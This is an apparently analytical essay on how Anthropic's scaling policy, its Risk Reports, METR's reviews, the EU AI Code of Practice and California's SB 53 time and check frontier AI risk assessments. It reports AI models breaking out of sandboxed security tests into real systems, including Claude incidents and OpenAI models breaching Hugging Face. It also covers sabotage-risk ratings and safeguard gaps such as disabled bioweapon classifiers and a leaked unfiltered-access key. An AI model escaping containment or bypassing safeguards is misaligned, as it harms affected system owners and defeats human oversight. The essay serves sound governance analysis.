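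Applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution meant that Anthropic no longer needed to know exactly how much Opus 4 could help a novice, but it did need to know how well its classifiers would resist an expert at jailbreaks. The second question is also hard, but it is easier to test, and the company can repair a weakness after release. Models with published weights are an exception, and according to a footnote in the same policy, they might be unable to pass ASL-3 testing at all.

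Finally, the developer needs a stricter standard ready to adopt. Anthropic could adopt ASL-3 for Opus 4 because it had spent months building it and was confident that the model did not need ASL-4. Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4. When it explained the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that one company might not be able to achieve some of the higher-level safeguards alone. A developer that can't rule out that its model has reached the next threshold, and has no stronger safeguards ready, can only narrow access to the model or withdraw it.

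Anthropic now uses reports on sabotage risk as a partial substitute for its threshold on automated research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and subjective. Even so, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

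### The incentive to finish the tests

Once the stricter safeguards are running, the developer has less reason to find out whether they are necessary. Finding that the model is dangerous would justify the safeguards already in place and might bring unwelcome attention, while finding that it is safe would let the company remove some filters that affect only a small share of its traffic. Biologists whose questions the filters wrongly block would benefit more from an answer, but they don't run the tests.

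Events after May 2025 are consistent with this objection. Version 2.2 of the policy said that testing and the decision should ideally take about a month. By August, when it released Opus 4.1, Anthropic was concentrating its biology tests on ruling out ASL-4. In February 2026 it still described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high.

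Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act, but it concluded that its own uncertainty weakened the case. A provisional label can also make it unclear whether a developer has kept its promises. One reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically broken an earlier commitment if Opus 4 was only being treated as an ASL-3 model.

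The reply is that the ordinary burden of proof creates a worse incentive, because a developer that may keep weak safeguards until tests prove a danger gains by testing slowly or badly. Under Anthropic's rule, unfinished tests meant extra computing, annoyed customers and more security work. The company also had to keep testing to show that each model didn't need ASL-4. It pursued the original question too, supporting an extensive laboratory trial among other studies. The results were ambiguous, and the studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

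The reply is convincing about safety, since the safeguards stayed in place while the question remained open. It is less convincing about what would be learned, because Anthropic had set no date for reporting what the further tests on Opus 4 had found or why they had failed to settle the question. Such a report would have been useful even after stronger models replaced Opus 4, because a slow laboratory study can show how far to trust the quick tests that developers will run on the next model.

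## Anthropic's Risk Reports: assessment by calendar while models run

Anthropic set no date for settling its doubts about Opus 4, but since February 2026 it has published Risk Reports on a schedule, every three to six months. Each report covers its models together, and the models stay in use while staff write it. A Risk Report goes further than a system card because Anthropic must also judge how well its safeguards work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk.

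The rules are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026. The company's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists that version as current.

### The deadlines in version 3.4

| Event | What is due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None, the calendar alone | A Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | A separate analysis of that model's risks | With the release |
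| Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed | A separate analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of the determination |
| A Risk Report needs outside review | Public comments from the reviewer | Requested within 30 days of the reviewer receiving the report |

Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models and safeguards as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August had a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest allowed, so it did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July. Anthropic did not have to produce a separate analysis either, because it didn't regard Opus 5 as an advance on its most capable model. Opus 5 had its own system card, but Anthropic could leave the fuller assessment to the next Risk Report, due by 14 February 2027.

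Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date. Anthropic explained that it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards, which is harder if staff have to add last-minute developments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

For internal models, the analysis is due "within 30 days of determining". The 30 days run from when Anthropic reaches a conclusion about the model, not from when staff start using it, and the policy sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion. Internal use of Mythos Preview, for example, began on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic could already see that the model was much stronger than earlier ones. If version 3.4 had been in force and Anthropic had made its determination that day, an analysis would have been due by 26 March. If Anthropic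 had first watched the model at work for a month, the deadline would have moved to late April.

Two other provisions limit this freedom. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research must appear in the next Risk Report. The company must also say whether its decisions to start using such models between reports still appear reasonable, given what it has learned since.

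The rule for internal models covers the risks of misaligned behaviour and automated research, but not weapons. Leaving out weapons makes sense if the only users are employees, but less sense once contractors have access, as the August report showed.

### From compute to the calendar

Anthropic's earlier policies tied testing more closely to technical progress. From October 2024, Anthropic had to do a full assessment each time "effective compute" grew fourfold, or after six months' worth of improvements made after the main training run. Before that, the limit for such improvements was three months' worth.

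Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. In an example from the current policy, a threefold increase in computing and a threefold gain in efficiency produce a ninefold increase in effective compute. If that is a normal year's progress, effective compute grows fourfold in about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year and fourfold in less than four months, so the next assessment is due sooner. The present calendar allows six months in either case.

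The policy's figures are illustrative, but a doubling is plausible. Scripps News reported on 5 November that, according to an independent analysis, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

Anthropic loosened the old schedule for practical reasons. It found that testing every three months forced its teams to run frequent evaluations when they could have been doing more comprehensive ones or improving their methods. This was a real drawback, particularly since many of the quick tests had stopped producing useful results by 2026. The separate analyses partly restore the link between assessment and progress. They are also harder to avoid by advancing in small steps, because Anthropic must compare each model with those it has already analysed in public, and small unreported advances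 eventually add up to a significant one. But the new policy relies on the company's opinion of what counts as "significantly" more capable, whereas the old one used a measured quantity.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses the models available to the public on 15 July and two unreleased ones, which Anthropic calls Model 1 and Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and Anthropic intends it for internal use only.

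It is hard to tell how large a step Model 2 is. On Anthropic's general capability index it scores about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates with a month of progress and suspects is an underestimate. On a test of how far a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, the gap is much wider:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

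The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) adds that Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a public release. Nobody outside the company would have known the model existed if Anthropic had left it out of the report. The policy may not have required Anthropic to include it, because Anthropic judged it only somewhat more capable, but the policy does allow Anthropic to add models voluntarily.

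In its best-known verdict, the report raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". This is the risk that a model with wide access carries out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic wrote that its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Senior people at the company argued for and against the change.

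The risk from automated research stayed at "low". However, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent reading published the day after the report, found the verdict noticeably less confident than before. Models now score so highly on Anthropic's clearest tests that the scores no longer rise when the models improve. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its main products. The company judged that this made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, which is roughly where its threshold for automated research applies.

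On 26 May, Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had applied to models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and it now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to the August report, Anthropic's models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the revision tracked the danger better, and it published the new wording well before the report. Even so, the models might have met the threshold that was in force in April. A developer that can revise its thresholds between reports can complete an assessment on time by making it less demanding.

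The schedule also affected the report itself. Anthropic had Mythos 5 check the draft misalignment section against internal messages, documents and code, which took the model 24 minutes. Mythos 5 wrote that the section was largely faithful but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and it objected to the complete removal of an incident it considered among the most informative. Anthropic called these criticisms fair and printed them, but published the section anyway. It added that with more time it would have been worth addressing some of the criticisms in greater detail. A model's opinion of its maker's assessment is weak evidence, but Anthropic's agreement gives these criticisms more weight.

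### The filter gap and the corrected February verdict

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers with Opus 4, as part of its ASL-3 safeguards, to block help with biological weapons. For the next eleven months, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

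A software setting meant only for internal use caused this by turning off both the blocking and the records that would have let anyone notice. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers the classifiers were designed for. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

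To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had typed in that period:

| Step | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| from Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, as part of the contractors' work | 378 |
| left over | 62 |

Staff read the remaining 62 conversations and another 30 chosen at random from the deliberate attempts. They found a handful with a possible harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. The search was broad and the conclusion is plausible, but it depends on one model having flagged the right conversations.

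Anthropic published its February report while the filters were still off. The report rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering that harm could arise on the contractor platforms. In August, Anthropic corrected the February rating to "low". It also wrote that the discovery increased the likelihood of similar problems it did not know about.

Anthropic had tested the classifiers and knew roughly how well they worked, but it had not checked that they were switched on everywhere. Further testing of the models would not have uncovered this error. An assessment that covers the whole company is more likely to find such a fault than a system card, which covers one model and which the developer seldom has reason to reopen. The duty to report departures from earlier descriptions also helps. Otherwise, a developer would be tempted to fix the setting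 without revisiting its earlier verdict.

The correction was slow, however. The gap ended in April, but the public did not learn of it until mid-August. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish separately when a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous than those it has already analysed in public, but not when it discovers that a safeguard has not been working.

A second incident on the same platforms involved a more powerful model. Acting on an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic was withholding this model from the public because it considered it too dangerous. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any model weights.

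### Internal use with fewer checks

Both incidents began with special access that Anthropic had created for its own purposes. Developers often place looser restrictions on internal users than on customers, and Anthropic's rules have done so for some time. Its October 2024 policy required a model for general access to withstand intensive attacks on its safeguards, but called for access controls and monitoring when the model was used internally or by trusted outsiders. Anthropic was already using Model 2 internally without the full set of pre-release tests.

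There are good reasons for some of this. Anthropic knows who its employees are and can cut off their access within minutes. Safety researchers often need a model without filters, and an employee is much less likely than a stranger to be seeking help with a weapon. Anthropic also reviews models before internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model for capabilities research.

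These reasons mostly concern misuse by people. They do little to reduce the danger from the model itself, which is greatest where it has access to the company's code, its training data and the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic claims in its August report that catastrophic harm from the main kinds of misalignment it considers is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use. Yet a model used only inside the company can skip tests that a public model must take. For misalignment, at least, this order of priority seems backwards. An internal-only model should face the full set of behaviour tests, even if it is excused from tests of how well its filters prevent misuse by outsiders.

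Anthropic accepts part of this criticism in its recommendations for the industry. It says that once AI can automate research, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders could not use a model to cause a catastrophe, and should take account of internal tools "that are less restricted than product surfaces". Anthropic presents this as a goal for all developers and does not promise to meet it alone.

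### When outsiders must review a report

Version 3.4 makes outside review compulsory if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, a power the Trust gained in April 2026. Otherwise a report needs review only if it meets two conditions together:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

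The threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research.

Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, with redactions only for legal reasons. They may then publish anything except confidential information. These are good terms, but Anthropic did not have to offer them for the August report, because the Trust had not asked for a review and the company held that none of its models had crossed the threshold.

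METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed parts of both reports anyway. Its review of the February report's section on automated research came out on 8 May and covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models (METR, 2026). By then the much stronger Mythos Preview had been in use inside Anthropic for more than ten weeks. The review did have an effect, since Anthropic planned to change the report and METR published an updated review in anticipation.

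The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) appeared on 20 October and examined the part of the August report in which the rating had changed. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report, with no access to the underlying data, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any passage or veto publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic commented, and said that none of its conclusions changed as a result.

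A veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it, because the reviewers know that a harsh verdict may never be published. METR disclosed the terms, so readers can take this into account. The review also came late, 67 days after the report and 97 days after the report's coverage date.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It saw a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

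This disagreement shows a weakness in the policy. If the models had crossed the threshold for automated research in July, a heavily redacted August report would have needed outside review. But Anthropic itself judges whether the threshold has been crossed, so it also determines whether anyone has to check that judgement. METR could question the judgement only because Anthropic had volunteered the access.

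Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company said it had based the decision on its forecasts for future models and the overall pace of its progress, not on anything it had seen its current models do. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that this model had probably not met the threshold.

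The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether the next Risk Report must have outside review. The policy requires outside review for a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has so far attributed the crossing to its expected progress, not to any particular model. Read narrowly, the policy might not require review of the next report. That would defeat the purpose of the threshold, which Anthropic deliberately wrote to include expected progress.

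### Evaluators with employee-like access

Anthropic has also promised outside evaluation that is broader than reviews of finished reports. In an essay in the autumn of 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies bring in "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within a company with access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors. By late November, Amodei had reported that the work had begun and proposed that legislation on frontier AI include such evaluators.

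The main advantage over METR's October review would be an earlier start. Someone reviewing a Risk Report starts after the company finishes writing it, when the models may already be three months old. An embedded evaluator could look at a new model in its first week of internal use and ask for a missing test while there is still time to run it. Evaluators could also find things the company had left out of the report.

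Preparing for outside access has already uncovered an incident that Anthropic had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were meant to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The January incident took place before the February report, so Anthropic also did not know about it when it issued its first set of verdicts.

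An outside reviewer may see evidence that the public does not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the same non-public data as its review of 5 November. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of the hidden material was open to several interpretations.

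Readers thus learn an independent organisation's opinion of the evidence, but they can't check its reasoning. Whether that is enough depends on how settled the subject is. An accountant can certify private accounts because accountants agree on what accounts should contain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI safety is ready for this kind of auditing. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Another expert with the same access might reach a different conclusion. Until methods improve, it would help if two evaluators from separate organisations examined the same evidence and published any disagreement.

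Not every outside test now comes with deeper access. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied on ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. The published observations dated from 23 September, 47 days before the release. METR referred readers to its newer assessment for a fuller picture.

### What follows from a bad report

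The largest change in 2026 was to what Anthropic must do after an unfavourable assessment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the original policy, under which the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so the change matters beyond Anthropic.

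Under version 3.4, no risk rating automatically forces Anthropic to withdraw a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate and how to respond. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's contribution to the danger small, the board and the Trust must also approve. Anthropic promises to delay its work in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before it proceeds. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic may also pause in other cases, but the policy does not require it to.

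Anthropic's central reason is competition. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models become too rigid, and it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

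The argument about competition explains why a company might refuse to promise an indefinite pause, but not why it could not promise a short one, such as suspending a single model for two weeks when a report uncovers a serious fault in its safeguards. Few competitors would gain a lasting lead from a pause that short.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. After reading the August report, Mowshowitz was grateful for the series and admitted having been wrong to doubt it, because Anthropic had revealed a good deal of alarming information it could have withheld. But Mowshowitz no longer takes such policies literally, and expects the company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless,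 and to treat a plainly dangerous model as though it had crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't.

That is a fair description of how Anthropic has behaved so far, and the company has mostly erred on the side of caution, as when it held back Mythos Preview. But a policy applied this way gives outsiders nothing to rely on if the company's judgement gets worse, or if the next unwelcome finding comes in the week of an important release.

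## The EU's interim report and California's release-day rule

The EU and California now apply rules to large developers that Anthropic can't rewrite, unlike its own policy, which it revised between reports more than once in 2026. In the EU, a company that follows the official code of practice must finish its risk assessment before releasing a model, but may submit the full written report three weeks later. In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments by release day, but state law doesn't specify how much assessment it must have done.

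The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. These companies must assess and reduce such risks. The Act leaves the method largely open, and the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one method. Signing the Code is voluntary and is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act.

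### What a signatory must finish before release

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must carry out a full assessment before placing a model on the market, at a minimum. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one through tests and modelling, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

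Measure 4.2 allows the company to go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it later decides they are unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code also describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods, much longer than the 24-hour check that preceded internal use of Mythos Preview. Qualified outsiders must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody suitable.

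A full assessment can still leave questions open. The company must include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that its tests missed some of what the model can do. A developer in Anthropic's position in May 2025 could therefore probably still release its model if it assumed the worst about the model's abilities and showed that strong safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. It would have to reach that judgement before the release.

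The Code's safeguards are weaker for internal use. Measure 4.2 applies to "use", which the Code defines to include use by the signatory itself, but the signatory has to complete the full assessment only before it puts the model on the market. Until then, it runs lighter tests, often automated, at points it chooses, such as after a set amount of training or when more users get access. Hundreds of employees could be working with a model that has passed only these lighter tests.

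### The interim Model Report

A signatory normally gives the EU AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model, unredacted except where national security laws require otherwise. Measure 7.7 allows up to 15 more business days if the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim report without delay.

| Part of the Model Report | Contents | Deadline with the extension |
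|---|---|---|
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including safety margins; foreseeable conditions in which it would no longer hold; how the company decided and what part outsiders played | Without delay |
| Changes to the wider risk picture (7.5) | Developments that matter beyond this model, such as a much more efficient design or written reasoning that people find harder to follow | Without delay |
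| Description of the model (7.1) | Design, abilities, past and expected uses, versions, and the instructions that govern its behaviour | Up to 15 business days after release |
| Evidence and safeguards (7.3) | All relevant test results and methods, at least five random samples from each relevant test, safeguards and their limits, security, and development plans for the next six months | Up to 15 business days after release |
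| Outside reports (7.4) | Available reports from external testers and security reviewers, or the reasons for having no external tester | Up to 15 business days after release |

The extension only gives the company more time to write up its assessment for the AI Office. The company needs to have the essential results already, because without them it could not honestly justify its decision in detail in the interim report.

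This is a sensible compromise, since collecting samples and describing methods takes time. But for three weeks the AI Office may have the company's argument without the evidence needed to check it, unless it uses its legal powers to demand documents sooner.

The most useful part of the interim report may be the list of conditions under which the justification would fail. Suppose a company writes that the risk is acceptable only while nobody has a universal jailbreak. If someone finds one three days after release, the AI Office can see at once that the argument no longer holds, without waiting for the test results. The list is therefore somewhat like an exit condition, but a failed justification leads first to a new assessment and an updated report. The company withdraws the model only if it then finds the risk unacceptable.

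The Code does not specify how the AI Office judges good faith, or whether a company must ask before release. The public might not learn of an extension, because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and there is no fixed date for publishing them. Neither the Commission nor any company appears to have said publicly whether anyone has used the interim route.

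### Duties after release

Once the model is on the market, the signatory must keep looking for signs that the risk has become unacceptable, for example through bug bounties, user reports and searches of public forums for misuse. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, that version's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can normally delay their publications by at most 30 business days. These terms are better for the evaluator than those of METR's October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

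Some events have fixed reporting deadlines. A signatory has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The time runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

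The company must update the Model Report whenever it has reason to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined", for example by a near miss or by better testing methods. If the cause is a deliberate change by the company, such as further training or a new tool, it must complete the new assessment and the update before customers get the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time", followed by five business days to deliver the approved update. A fixed number of days would be more helpful than "a reasonable amount of time", given that Anthropic took about four months to disclose its missing filters.

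For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless one of these exceptions applies:

- The model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

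The exception for an imminent successor spares a company from writing an update on a model it is about to surpass, and the successor needs its own Model Report. But customers may keep using the older model for months. The exception also depends on a planned launch, and the Code sets no deadline for the skipped update if that launch is delayed. A company that releases a stronger model every few months might rarely have to send a six-monthly update.

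The "similarly safe or safer" rule is a broader shortcut. A company can use it for a given risk if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and nothing else about it can suggest a material increase in risk. The company can then skip outside testing before release, and it doesn't have to give evaluators free access afterwards or publish the summary. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the company has already assessed in full.

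The comparison works less well when the tests can no longer distinguish between models, as happened with many of Anthropic's tests on Mythos Preview. A stronger successor could get the same scores, and the comparison would show no increase. The Code requires state-of-the-art tests and a wide safety margin, which should limit the problem if companies take both requirements seriously.

The rules for choosing a reference model are also generous. A company can use any model it released before the Code's publication in July 2025, if it knows the model well and has no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, meets the date condition. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is far longer than the 15 business days allowed for a late report, and in this case the skipped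 work may include actual tests.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on these companies have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and require safeguards. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its preferred first step, with the formal powers available if those dialogues aren't enough.

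The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The Commission did not name the companies, and it left out some developers it had recently been in close contact with, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

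In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

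By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards, and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups wanted the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, since the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

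That capacity is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With so few staff, a three-week delay in a report may matter less than the time that then passes before anyone reads it.

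Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out another weakness, which more staff would not fix. Companies still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. This affects the interim report in particular, because a company can satisfy the AI Office's form with a judgement reached under its own lenient criteria. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what companies choose.

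Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. Those that haven't must still meet the Act's requirements, and Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects them to have found "another way" to do so. They can't simply invoke the Model Report and its 15-day extension, because both are features of the Code. They have to persuade the AI Office by other means that they assess and reduce their risks, and they face the same fines if they fail.

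The EU's AI Act may not cover models that never go on sale. OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that companies can't assume the Act excludes such models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. If it doesn't, the EU has little control over the period when a developer knows least about its model.

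### California's release-day report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

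A large developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Some of the contents are basic, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. The report must also summarise:

- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
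- whatever else the developer did to follow its framework for this model.

A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but should describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns permit.

Under this law, the late reports of 2025 would have been violations if the models were large enough to be covered. Labeling a model "experimental", as Google did, would probably not have exempted it. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, which plausibly covers contractors who rate a model's answers, but a product open to every free user is hard to fit into that exemption.

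But the duty is to publish on time, and the assessment need only be as complete as the developer's framework requires. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish this framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, but it doesn't have to prohibit release while a test is still running. A developer may also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore relax a rule, release a model under the new one and explain the change almost a month later.

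Every three months, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. On the default schedule, a model can be in internal use for most of a quarter before the office learns about it. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

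Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury, and other kinds of harm mostly have to be catastrophic. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company that injured nobody might not qualify under California's definition, but developers would have to report a serious one to the EU within five days.

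California's penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million. The California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and it protects employees who report dangers.

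No official has to approve a release in California. The Office of Emergency Services can read the reports, but SB 53 does not let it test a model, delay a launch or order a withdrawal. The EU does not require approval either, though it can act against a model after release. Proposals to require government permission go well beyond both systems.

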